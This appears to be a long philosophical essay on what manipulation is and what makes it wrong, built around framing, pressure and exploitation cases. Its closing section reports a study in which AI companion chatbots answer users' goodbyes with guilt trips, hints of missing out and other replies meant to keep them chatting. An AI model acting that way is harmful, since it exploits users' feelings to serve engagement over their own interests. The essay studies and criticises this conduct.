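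### Doing without a definition

Perhaps no definition covers all these cases, as the philosopher Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 after finding counterexamples to several proposals. She listed features related to manipulation, among them shrewdness, deviousness, ulterior motives, playing on nonrational impulses and making it awkward to say no. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that no feature is sufficient and "no single condition … is even necessary". In her view, certain combinations amount to manipulation, but there is no sharp way to say which. Barnhill found this view tempting, though she offered her own account.

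Cohen's theory is a more elaborate version of the same idea. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten typical features. None of them is necessary, but the more of them an influence has, the clearer a case of manipulation it is. Several concern the influencer, such as what he intends, how strongly he intends it, whether he acts for his own sake and whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan. Others concern how he works on the target, for example by getting into her head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting her rational control, or not being open about what he is doing. The remaining two are the effect on the target and how unexpected the influence is in the circumstances.

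*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025) argues that a metaphor unites the cluster of features we associate with manipulation, and that we call an influence manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a machine. Cohen calls this "mechanification". Most of what people say to each other mixes nonrational influence with rational persuasion, and usually nobody minds. As the features change by degrees, we come to see the influencer as pulling levers.

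This fits the guilt trip. Mike understands Janice's affection for her parents and uses it to produce a particular decision. The nagging son is a less clear case. He acts for his own sake, but he is open about it, he needs little insight into his mother, and parents expect teenagers to nag. The theory also avoids the abrupt change between Wednesday and Thursday. If the mother buys the phone on Thursday, against her own judgment, her son has subverted her rational control as well as pestering her. That makes it a clearer case of manipulation than it would have been on Monday, though the theory allows that he may have been manipulating her then too.

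A drawback of Cohen's theory is that it gives less help when people disagree. He thinks that perception determines which combinations of features count, and people don't all perceive the same thing. For example, Barnhill finds Lars von Trier's films sad and disturbing but not manipulative, while the critic Richard Brody called the director's *Antichrist* "cheaply manipulative". On Barnhill's account, they disagree about whether the films make viewers sadder than the events warrant, and they could argue about that scene by scene. Cohen's list of ten features would also give them things to argue about, but if they agreed on all ten and still saw the film differently, his theory would offer no further test.

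Even if no definition of manipulation covers every case, Noggle may have identified an important feature of many of them. If Janice cancels a trip she thought she should take, she can complain that her father got her to act against her own judgment. Tonya can complain that Irving shouldn't have threatened her, but not that he got her to act against her judgment, because she did what was best for her once he had made the threat.

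## A surgeon's true statistics and the border with rational persuasion

A surgeon believes his patient should have an operation that 10% of patients don't survive. He wants her consent, so he tells her that 90% survive, expecting this to sound less frightening, and she agrees. The figure is true, and she could easily have worked out the death rate from it. He hasn't given her a false belief, and he would treat her just as well if she refused.

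The surgeon also hasn't withheld anything his patient needed. By contrast, Gorin describes a researcher in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* who recruits dying patients for a drug trial. The researcher admits that the new drug often has serious side effects, but truthfully adds that it extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. Many people would prefer one comfortable month to two bad ones, and the patients can't work out from "twice as long" that the drug would give them only two months.

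The surgeon relies on what psychologists call a framing effect, in which people choose differently when they hear the same facts in different words. In the best-known medical experiment on framing, published in 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. As *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains, surgery offered a clear advantage over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Some participants read how many people lived, and others read how many died. Given these figures, 18% of the first group chose radiation, compared with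 44% of the second. The doctors were about as susceptible as the patients.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (2013) found that people who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose surgery than people who saw survival rates alone or both rates. A randomised study in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (2020) found the same pattern for a cancer treatment that was more effective but more toxic. This helps the surgeon a little, because if people who know both figures choose much as they would after hearing only the survival rate, he may not have changed his patient's decision. But in that case he could have given her both figures and she would have made the same choice.

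Sometimes the wording seems to make no difference. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports a trial in which 91 students read summaries of medical evidence worded in positive or negative terms. On a scale from 3 to 30, their readiness to use the treatments averaged 16.6 after the positive version and 17.1 after the negative one. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the students weren't weighing a risk of dying in surgery. Still, the surgeon can't be sure his wording will work on any particular patient.

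If it does work, he is exploiting a general weakness. He needs no special knowledge of this patient, just as the house seller doesn't need to know his buyers before he bakes cookies. Education doesn't remove the weakness. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* (2020) found that training reduced several framing effects in medical students and young doctors, but that the surgeon's kind, which describes one feature in positive or negative terms, may be among the hardest to eliminate. The weakness account can therefore explain why someone might call him manipulative, but the pressure account can't, because he has not made refusing any more unpleasant. He still seems close to rational persuasion, since he gives his patient a relevant fact and lets her weigh it.

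### Choosing words when no wording is neutral

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a nudge, a deliberate change in how someone presents a choice that steers people without removing options or adding significant costs. They had in mind changes that help people choose better. A cafeteria manager nudges her customers if she puts the fruit at eye level so that they will eat more of it, and the surgeon's choice of words is also a nudge.

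Some defenders of nudges argue that such influence can't be manipulative because nobody can avoid it. The surgeon has to describe the risk as a survival rate or a death rate, and if he gives both, one has to come first. The manager has to put something at eye level.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers, including a rival for the job. He uses the crush to bump the rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some jostling was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. In the same way, people can't avoid all non-rational influence on one another, but it doesn't follow that they may use it deliberately.

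The reply shows that the defence is inadequate as it stands, but Jones could have stood still, and the surgeon has no equivalent option. A surgeon who knows about framing effects will expect any wording to influence his patient's choice one way or the other, and choosing the wording by coin toss would be a poor way to respect her.

The surgeon can still try to make the wording matter less. He can give the patient both figures, and once she has agreed, he can remind her that one patient in ten dies and ask whether she still wants the operation. In related experiments on choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) reports that the effect of wording disappeared when people read both descriptions of the sure option. If the surgeon decides not to remind his patient because she might change her mind, he is relying on the wording and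 can't claim that this was unavoidable.

The manager has fewer alternatives, since only some of the food can be at eye level. Gorin imagines a manager who puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line because customers tend to take what they reach first. Gorin thinks this manager manipulates at least some of them, although they remain free to walk on. If so, the difference between him and the manager who promotes fruit has to do with whether the arrangement serves the customers' reasons or only his own. Several philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from persuasion this way.

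### Bad reasons and good ones

Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". This describes a salesman who assures a customer that a car will hold its value because it is red, but it doesn't describe the surgeon very well, since a 90% chance of survival is a good reason to have an operation one needs. Mills could say that the bad reason is the comforting sound of the word "survive", but the surgeon never offers that to the patient as a reason.

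Mills also says that manipulators treat reasons as levers and care only whether they work. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that this doesn't fit her definition, since a good reason can work as well as a bad one. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later read about the plan in his journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and she was right to act on his advice.

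Jason Hanna proposed in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational influence that affects the target's deliberation "for the worse". On this view, whether the surgeon manipulates his patient depends on how his words affect her thinking. A patient who panics at any mention of death might think more clearly after hearing the survival rate. In a similar case from Gorin, a doctor frames the facts so that a severely depressed patient can make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. By Hanna's standard, the doctor has improved her deliberation and so hasn't manipulated her in this way. Gorin says that the doctor has manipulated her, but that there is nothing wrong with it. Hanna's standard also can't explain why the man with the journal is manipulative, since his advice improved his target's deliberation.

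Gorin himself thinks manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". He contrasts it with honest persuasion. Someone who notices a flaw in his own argument while trying to convince a friend will usually stop, even if she hasn't seen it, because he wants her to be convinced for good reasons, whereas a manipulator would carry on.

Gorin's draft distinguishes three ways influence can fail to track reasons, and the surgeon's case has a version of each. If the surgeon is paid for every operation, he may recommend one that he thinks his patient has no good reason to have. He may think she does have good reason but not care, because he would want the fee anyway. Or he may recommend the operation because it would be good for her, and drop the idea if new evidence showed that it wouldn't. Gorin still counts this last surgeon as manipulative if he chooses his words only because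 they will get her to agree.

Gorin says that such a manipulator's methods have no connection with the reasons for what he wants the target to do, but the survival rate is one of the patient's reasons for having the operation. Gorin would therefore have to apply his test to the surgeon's choice of wording, not to the statistic. This need not count a teacher as manipulative if she knows three sound proofs of a theorem and picks the one that will convince her students. A clear proof convinces them by helping them see why the theorem is true, whereas saying "90% survive" could reassure the patient just as well if the operation were not worth the risk. Klenk bases his definition of manipulation on this contrast. He thinks manipulation is negligent influence, because manipulators don't choose their methods for their potential to reveal reasons to the target.

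Gorin's account may still count too much as manipulation. A barrister might make a sound argument only because her client is paying her, and would argue just as hard for the other side. It would be odd to say that she manipulates the judge. The judge knows what barristers do, whereas the woman who got two months of good advice had no idea what it was for. Her adviser's hidden plan may explain her complaint better than his indifference to her reasons.

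In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) holds that a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. This account depends more on what happens to the target. Like Barnhill, Renzo denies that drugging someone is manipulation. His reason is that a manipulator needs the target to think. Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence, but they do so because Tom pretends to enjoy the work. In another of Renzo's examples, a man does the right thing for the wrong reason, supporting anti-discrimination policies at work only because someone has persuaded him that his boss will be impressed.

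Suppose the patient should have the operation. On Renzo's view, the surgeon manipulates her only if he gets her to choose it for the wrong reason. She would say she agreed because her chances were good, which sounds like the right reason. But if she would have refused on hearing that 10% die, her chances can't fully explain her choice, because they are the same either way. The surgeon's intention also matters, since Renzo's 2025 statement of the view requires that the manipulator try to make the target fall short. A surgeon who mentions survival to keep her from panicking is helping her respond to her reasons. Another might use the same words because he is afraid she will think too hard about the risk, and it seems right to call only this second surgeon manipulative.

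### Quoting Scripture without believing it

In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and the Bible, but he regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his policies, and some of these voters support him as a result. Gorin uses the case to show that a manipulator can engage people's ability to reason, because Jones needs them to infer that he shares their outlook and to treat this as a reason to vote for him.

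All four accounts can explain why this is manipulative. Jones passes off what he considers a bad reason as a good one, as Mills requires. His voters deliberate worse because they have misjudged him. He would quote anything else that worked equally well. The voters end up supporting him for the wrong reason, even if his policies are good for them.

But the case involves a good deal of deception. Jones may never say that he is a believer, and the quotations may be accurate, but he wants his audience to conclude that he is like them when he knows he isn't. The case shows that manipulation can work through reasoning, but not that it can do so without deception.

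To test that, suppose Jones tells the voters he isn't religious. He then quotes a passage of Scripture about caring for strangers and argues that anyone who accepts it should support his refugee policy. He still doesn't believe Scripture has any authority and still hopes to win votes with it, but he no longer seems to be manipulating anyone. The political philosopher John Rawls defended this kind of argument in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), provided the speaker explains what he is doing and admits that he doesn't accept the premises.

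Mills would presumably agree, because Jones no longer disguises anything. Renzo can agree too, if the voters' faith really gives them a reason to help refugees. Gorin's view is harder to apply. If Jones chose the passage only because it polls well, his influence still fails to track reasons in Gorin's sense, yet his listeners have everything they need to judge the argument.

Someone who tells no lies can also fall short of rational persuasion by being selective. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who gives Bob accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true, but withholds facts she thinks would mislead him. Breakey argues that Anna manipulates Bob, even though she means to lead him to the truth. The surgeon who gives only the survival rate has a better defence than Anna, because his patient can work out the death rate herself.

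### Fear and sympathy

The surgeon's wording works on his patient's feelings, but that may not be what separates it from rational persuasion. Graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving also work on people's feelings. A smoker may have known for years that cigarettes cause cancer and so learn nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung. Noggle, following Blumenthal-Barby, denies that such warnings are obviously manipulative.

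The photograph may help the smoker take seriously something he already believes. Gorin allows for this when he writes that an emotion sometimes makes it possible for a person to recognise her reasons. Fear of a disease that kills a great many smokers is hardly irrational, and a smoker who feels none has arguably misjudged his situation.

Fear can also distort judgment. In one of Gorin's political cases, officials want a law that would strengthen their power and enrich their backers. They frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened people give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so few of them object. If the danger were real and the law would reduce it, the officials could reasonably have described the danger in frightening terms.

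Appeals to imagine how someone else feels are similar. A father who asks his son how he would like it if the other children left him out is using a feeling to teach him. The boy may learn how his behaviour feels to the child he excluded, which is relevant to whether he should continue. Noggle finds it hard to believe that all appeals to the Golden Rule are manipulative, even when they rely more on feeling than on fact. But sympathy for one person can make us neglect what we owe to others. American courts generally forbid lawyers to ask jurors to put themselves in an injured person's place when they set damages, because jurors are supposed to be fair to both sides.

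An influencer can also use an emotion that has nothing to do with the decision. Gorin mentions someone who makes another person sad because that person tends to behave reasonably when sad. Even if she then makes an excellent decision, her sadness wasn't a response to anything relevant to it. Widening the idea of rational persuasion to include fitting emotions would improve it, but we would still have to say which emotions fit, and that depends on what reasons the person has.

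### Whose reasons count

In the lung cancer figures, surgery gives the better chance of living five years, but more radiation patients are alive after one year. Suppose a woman's main wish is to see her first grandchild, who is due in the spring. She has good reason to choose radiation. Her surgeon thinks people should aim for the longest possible life, so he frames the figures to steer her towards surgery. He has led her away from her reasons as she sees them, even though by his own standards he has helped her respond to them.

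The reasons she accepts can't be the only ones that count, because people can accept terrible reasons. In an example of Gorin's, Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and persuades him, intending that Jacques will kill himself, and he does. James has surely manipulated Jacques, even though he hasn't impaired Jacques's reasoning and the suicide makes sense given what Jacques believes. To explain this in terms of Jacques's reasons, we have to say that he had reasons to live that he failed to see.

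If the standard is the reasons people really have, whether or not they see them, we can criticise both James and the surgeon. But then somebody has to decide what those reasons are, and the surgeon could claim that the woman is wrong to care more about the spring than about the next five years. A doctor who sincerely misjudged her reasons might also count as having manipulated her, unless the definition required him to intend that she fall short of the standard.

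The remaining option is to judge influence by the reasons the influencer accepts, as Mills does, and as Noggle did in *Manipulative Actions* with his ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Gorin objects that this overlooks people who manipulate others into doing what the manipulators think is right. Noggle has a fair reply, since a doctor can want his patient to make the right decision and still try to get it by making her more afraid than he thinks she should be. This option has more trouble with people like Egon, who thinks others reason well whenever they serve his interests.

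The political theorist Keith Dowding demands more of the influencer. His ideal conditions for democratic persuasion rule out appealing to reasons that the speaker doesn't accept or emotions that she doesn't share. They exclude Jones's appeal when he pretends to be religious, but also when he is open about his disbelief. Outside politics, this rule would be too strict. For example, an atheist nurse might remind a Catholic patient that his church allows people to refuse burdensome treatment. She doesn't recognise the church's authority, but he does, and she is helping him think through his own question.

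The surgeon can avoid much of this difficulty by asking his patient what she hopes for and then giving her both figures for the period she cares about. The difficulty returns if he thinks she is hoping for the wrong thing.

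## Manipulating a friend for her own good and what makes manipulation wrong

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle asks whether manipulation can be wrong when it helps the target and supports her own decision. In his example, Tonya has decided to leave a partner who abuses her. A few weeks later she is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Noggle doesn't specify what Irving does, so suppose he truthfully reminds Tonya that her sister predicted she would go crawling back within a month. Tonya is proud and can't bear to prove her sister right, so she stays away. Irving knows that the violence is a much better reason to stay away than the sister's sneer, but he has already talked to Tonya about the violence and it didn't help.

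Suppose that a year later Tonya is renting Irving's spare room and has decided to move in with a new partner, who is kind to her. Irving doesn't want to lose the rent, so he tells her, again truthfully, that her sister thinks she can't last a year without a man. Tonya then decides not to move out.

Both times, Irving plays on Tonya's pride without lying. Almost everyone would condemn what he does about the spare room. It is harder to say whether he does anything wrong when he keeps her away from the man who hit her.

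### Harm and benefit

Harm explains most of what is wrong in the spare-room case, since Tonya gives up a home with someone she loves so that Irving can collect rent. But if manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, manipulating people for their own good could never be wrong in any respect. Few philosophers accept that, and people who object to paternalistic nudges don't usually change their minds when they hear that the nudges work.

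An influencer can be mistaken about what is good for someone. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who tend to know less. That gives Irving a reason to hesitate, because Tonya may only want to fetch her passport. But it is a weak objection if he has understood the situation correctly.

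The philosopher Kate Manne goes further in a 2012 workshop draft, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, arguing that manipulating someone into happiness against her will doesn't benefit her at all. Manne finds the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness, "creepy rather than cute". On Manne's "veto power" view, things like love and pleasure are good for a person only if she is willing to have them, and she can also be unwilling to get them in a particular way.

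Manne doesn't count a mere craving as willingness, so she could say that Tonya still wants to stay away from her partner despite the temptation. Tonya might still veto being goaded, but it is hard to believe that her veto would cancel the benefit, because she is better off if she escapes a beating, however Irving managed it. Manne herself allows for manipulation as a last resort, and for secret plans the target would probably welcome, such as a surprise party.

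Manne is more convincing about who is entitled to complain. Suppose Frank gives Jane sapphire earrings that he stole. He has wronged their owner, while Jane has merely benefited from his misconduct. Amélie's targets, unlike Jane, can complain on their own behalf. Likewise, if Irving acts wrongly, he wrongs Tonya, and an explanation that mentions only a general rule against meddling leaves that out.

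### Whether Tonya loses any autonomy

Many people would say that Irving interferes with Tonya's autonomy, her ability to run her life by her own decisions. That fits the spare-room case, in which he overturns a decision she has made. But when he keeps her away from her abusive partner, he is protecting her decision. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it interferes with autonomy could conclude that he does nothing wrong in this second case. Or they could say that he reduces Tonya's autonomy for an evening and increases it over the following year, so the wrong is real but outweighed. This won't satisfy people who think we may not undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

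The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has little to do with what makes manipulation wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that manipulation doesn't take away the target's ability to choose, and usually depends on her making a choice. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless and some of it is valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by managing what the other person sees and feels.

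Her opponents can reply that a choice can be less autonomous and still be a choice. False information makes it harder for people to achieve their own aims, and pressure can compromise autonomy even when it falls short of coercion. The point about false information doesn't apply to Tonya, who believes nothing false, so they have to say that she gives her sister's opinion too much weight. If Irving had threatened to end the friendship, they would have to say instead that he made one of her options worse. Autonomy can therefore count against both playing on a weakness and applying pressure, but for different reasons.

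Buss's opponents can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would welcome is not the wrongful kind. Romance includes both kinds. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave argues on grounds of autonomy that some seduction is always presumptively wrong, even if it involves no force or fraud and doesn't exploit anyone's desperate circumstances.

Greenspan gives an example that helps answer the first part of Buss's argument. An administrator always brings up serious matters when a colleague is about to teach a class, and he acts so agitated that she becomes agitated too. After a while she realises what he is doing and refuses to decide anything on the spot. She still makes her own choice, and makes it well, but Greenspan thinks the administrator has violated her autonomy by bringing a distracting influence into her deliberation. Tonya could make a similar complaint if she recognised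 what Irving was doing and stayed away for her own reasons.

### Using a person's judgment as a tool

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Renzo argues that a manipulator makes the target's ability to respond to reasons serve his own ends. This fits the spare-room case better than the more obvious Kantian view that a manipulator operates his target like a device. Tonya thinks about her situation and decides for herself, but Irving uses her judgment to get her to act against her interests.

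When Irving keeps Tonya away from her abusive partner, he seems to be serving her end rather than his own. Renzo replies that a paternalistic manipulator still imposes the end that the target should achieve her goal, and doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. That fairly describes Irving, who has decided that Tonya will keep her resolution whether or not she still wants to. But a friend who reasons with her also wants her to keep it and relies on her judgment, as Irving does. The difference has to be that Irving gets her to act for a poor reason.

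Renzo's explanation therefore fits manipulation that exploits a weakness better than manipulation that applies pressure. Irving might tell his friend that he will end the friendship if she goes back. If she stays away because she would miss him, she has responded sensibly to a loss he really would impose. He has used her judgment, but a landlord who announces his terms also uses his tenant's judgment.

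Noggle's explanation has a similar limit. He thinks manipulation is bad because the mistakes it induces are bad, but if Tonya gives in to the threat because she values the friendship, she makes no mistake. When she keeps her resolution out of pride, she makes the mistake of caring too much about a sneer, but that mistake protects her. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a worry that the badness of a mistake doesn't explain why people feel violated by a manipulator. A misprinted timetable also causes mistakes, but people don't feel violated by it.

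### Fair terms between friends

Greenspan thinks the target's complaint is about unfair terms of social exchange, and compares manipulation to price-fixing. A manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice, "whether by deception or some other means". On this view, Irving takes too much control over how Tonya sees her options if he plays on her pride, and over the options themselves if he threatens to end the friendship. Of the explanations so far, only this one makes playing on a weakness and applying pressure objectionable for the same reason without relying on deception or harm.

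For Greenspan, a friend's fair share of power over Tonya's decision depends on the relationship. We generally allow someone to cheer up a melancholy friend by turning the conversation to the good things in her life, without announcing his purpose, since that might spoil the effect. If Tonya told Irving when she moved out to say whatever it took to stop her from going back, he would be using authority she gave him, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song. Greenspan also imagines a disloyal crew that takes the opportunity to mutiny. Irving would resemble that crew if he later used what he had learned as her friend to keep her as his lodger.

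If Tonya never asked for Irving's help, she may have a complaint even though she agrees with the result. In another of Greenspan's cases, the members of a department don't want to give a woman tenure but don't want to be seen criticising her, so they put a colleague known for her high academic standards in charge of the committee. The colleague knows what they are doing, values her own standards and shares their view of the candidate, but she can still resent being used as a puppet. Tonya might likewise be glad that she is proud and that she stayed away, but still dislike how Irving used her pride.

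Greenspan also considers what could be said to a manipulator who doesn't care about fairness. His target may stop trusting him, and he usually needs her trust. If Tonya finds out that Irving manipulated her, she may wonder what he is up to the next time he tells her something about her family.

### Taking advantage of a weakness or a need

We would naturally say that Irving exploits Tonya's pride, but people also exploit each other's needs. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) defines exploitation as using a person or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which covers both cases. He doesn't consider exploitation wrong by definition, but he thinks we usually object to it because we find it shameful to exploit someone and degrading to be exploited.

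Suppose that on the night Tonya leaves her partner she has nowhere to sleep, and Irving offers her his spare room at three times the normal rent. She accepts, and her judgment is fine, since a bed at that price is better than the street. Her complaint is about the price, and she would have none if he charged the normal rent. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* argues that the deepest wrong of exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse.

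A year later, Irving plays on her pride to stop her moving in with her new partner, and lowering the rent wouldn't answer her complaint about that. Even if the room were a bargain, he would still have got her to turn down something better by making her worry about her sister. Someone can take advantage of a need without changing how the target thinks, because the need already gives her a good reason to accept bad terms, but someone who takes advantage of a weakness wants her to give something more weight than it deserves.

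Pressuring someone often resembles using their need for something. Irving's threat to end the friendship is much more effective if Tonya has lost touch with everyone else, as people who leave controlling partners may have done. She doesn't have to misjudge anything to give in. But the threat makes his friendship depend on a decision that ought to be hers, whereas with the room he charged her a high price.

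For Vrousalis, an exploiter must benefit. Irving gains nothing by helping his friend stay away from her abusive partner, so by that definition he doesn't exploit her. Wood's remark about degradation may still apply, because it can be humiliating to learn that a friend knew exactly which insult would work, even if he used it out of kindness.

### The manipulator's character and the target's rights

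Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, treats being manipulative as a vice. She follows Aristotle, who saw virtue as a mean between two extremes. A manipulative person goes too far in influencing others, or does it in the wrong way, with the wrong people or for the wrong ends. Someone at the other extreme won't offer useful advice, or lets a drunk guest drive home. This helps with Tonya's case, because a friend who said nothing as she packed, out of respect for her choices, would also be failing her.

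Baron's account is less helpful for explaining what Irving does to Tonya. He may be a straightforward man who was desperate that evening, in which case one remark about her sister hardly reveals a vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that coercion is an excess of influence, and so is pestering someone with good arguments she has asked not to hear. We can use Baron's account to criticise both Irving's use of pride and his use of threats, but we need something else to determine when either goes too far.

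The philosopher Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that nothing about manipulation itself makes it wrong. On her view, manipulating someone wrongs that person only if it infringes some other right they have. Parmer (2024) describes her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A business negotiator may play on his opponent's ego, but may not dig up sensitive facts about the opponent's past to make him too ashamed to bargain well. A police negotiator who exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity doesn't owe him an apology. Gibert concludes that making someone's reasoning worse isn't wrong in itself.

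Parmer replies that locking people up is normally wrong too, yet nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for it, because he forfeited his right to object by taking hostages. Parmer also points out that many people do criticise the business negotiators' tactics. Even if the tactics are acceptable, people who enter a negotiation may give up a claim against being manipulated without giving up their privacy, just as someone who invites a guest into her house doesn't allow him to break down the door. These replies seem right, and they make Tonya's case a problem for Gibert's view, since she is neither bargaining with Irving nor holding anyone hostage.

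In one of Gibert's cases, Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. She truthfully tells him that their friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. But Irving hasn't misled Tonya. He might have betrayed a confidence, but not if the whole family heard what the sister said. Gibert would therefore have to identify some other right that Irving infringes when he keeps Tonya in his spare room, or conclude that he hasn't wronged her, which is hard to accept.

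Parmer objects that Gibert's rights are ad hoc, since she has no general theory of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that we should have independent reason to believe in these rights, and cites further criticism by Renzo. On Renzo's own view, Gibert doesn't need to find another right, because using someone's judgment against them is already the wrong. Gibert's view also fits badly with what *Manipulative Actions* observes, that people who would never assault or rob their friends often manipulate them. If so, much of what is wrong with manipulation is not a violation of the most familiar rights.

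### How wrong manipulation is

Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. Noggle recasts Tonya as a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving as the interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Condemning him would be as implausible as Kant's view that we may never lie, even to save a life.

A milder position is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but stronger considerations may outweigh that wrong. On this view the interrogator is justified, but he ought to use honest means if they would find the bomb just as quickly. Others hold that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, so in some situations it isn't wrong at all and the interrogator would have no moral reason to look for another method. Noggle finds a combination of the two views more plausible, and Baron defended something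 like it in 2014. On the combined view, we normally presume that manipulation is wrong, but the presumption doesn't apply to a feint in football or a sad scene in a play. Where it does apply, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong.

Noggle thinks Irving's treatment of the Tonya who left her abusive partner is justified but pro tanto wrong, because it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. That doesn't quite show that he did anything wrong. Driving a friend to the station would be better than lending her the bus fare, but lending her the fare isn't wrong. Better evidence is that, if Tonya finds out, it seems appropriate for Irving to say "I'm sorry, I couldn't think what else to do." Unlike the hostage taker, she has done nothing to forfeit an apology. If she had asked him to stop her by any means, he would have nothing to apologise for.

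Cohen rejects even the presumption and thinks manipulation is "not even typically bad". In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that it isn't pro tanto wrong because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He adds that it isn't pro tanto bad either, because it works as a "social lubricant" that people need to get along. A host who uses a little flattery to calm a nervous guest would be an example.

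The first argument has a gap, since every case could be wrong for one of several reasons even if no single reason applied to them all. The second has one too, since people can't do without painful medical treatment, but the pain still counts against it. Cohen's strongest evidence is the nervous guest, because it is hard to find anything to regret in that case. But many people wouldn't call what the host does manipulation. Cohen is free to use the word more broadly, but he still has to explain why Irving shouldn't have kept Tonya in his spare room.

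### Manipulation by people without power

Before she left, Tonya may have manipulated her partner. Suppose she praised his generosity, knowing he was vain about it, so that he would let her visit her sister. She would have played on a weakness for her own benefit, as Irving did to keep his lodger, but few people would blame her.

Greenspan calls this kind of manipulation "compensatory". The partner can't reasonably complain about unfair terms when he made them unfair by treating an ordinary visit as something he could forbid. Her other examples are milder, such as employees who let a boss believe a good idea was his own because he would reject it if it came from them. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, has suggested that prisoners' manipulation may be "a low-key way of fighting back" against a system that has taken away their freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that children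 may manipulate people because they have no other equally effective way to get what they want.

Manne notices that readers forgive manipulative women in fiction more easily than manipulative men. One of her examples is the Marquise de Merteuil in *Dangerous Liaisons*, who says she had to become skilful because a man could ruin a woman with a few words. Manne thinks manipulators see other people as playthings, and she asks why women whom everyone treats as playthings should not treat others the same way. She leaves the question open, though she calls manipulative behaviour "deeply inhumane".

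Greenspan's explanation suggests that a lack of power doesn't always justify manipulation. Tonya's partner has no fair complaint about her flattery because he controls whether she can leave the house. If Tonya had played on her sister's guilt to borrow money the sister couldn't spare, Tonya's lack of power would make this easier to forgive, but her sister would still have a fair complaint because she hadn't taken that power away.

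## Companion chatbots that pressure users not to leave

AI companions are chatbots that companies offer as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. When a user says goodbye, some respond with messages that people would call a guilt trip if a friend had sent them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common these messages are and tested how they affect people.

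Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners gain when users stay longer. The owners can often tell when someone is about to leave, because many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the logs of three chatbots, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

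### What the apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells". A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side of a short chat. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a ready-made goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of them sorted the manipulative replies into six types. A reply could suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something she would miss, or imply that her leaving would hurt the chatbot. It could also press her for an answer, carry on as though she hadn't said goodbye, or describe holding her back.

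PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Making money from advertising does not by itself explain the differences, because Chai carries advertising, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, and its rate was far lower than theirs.

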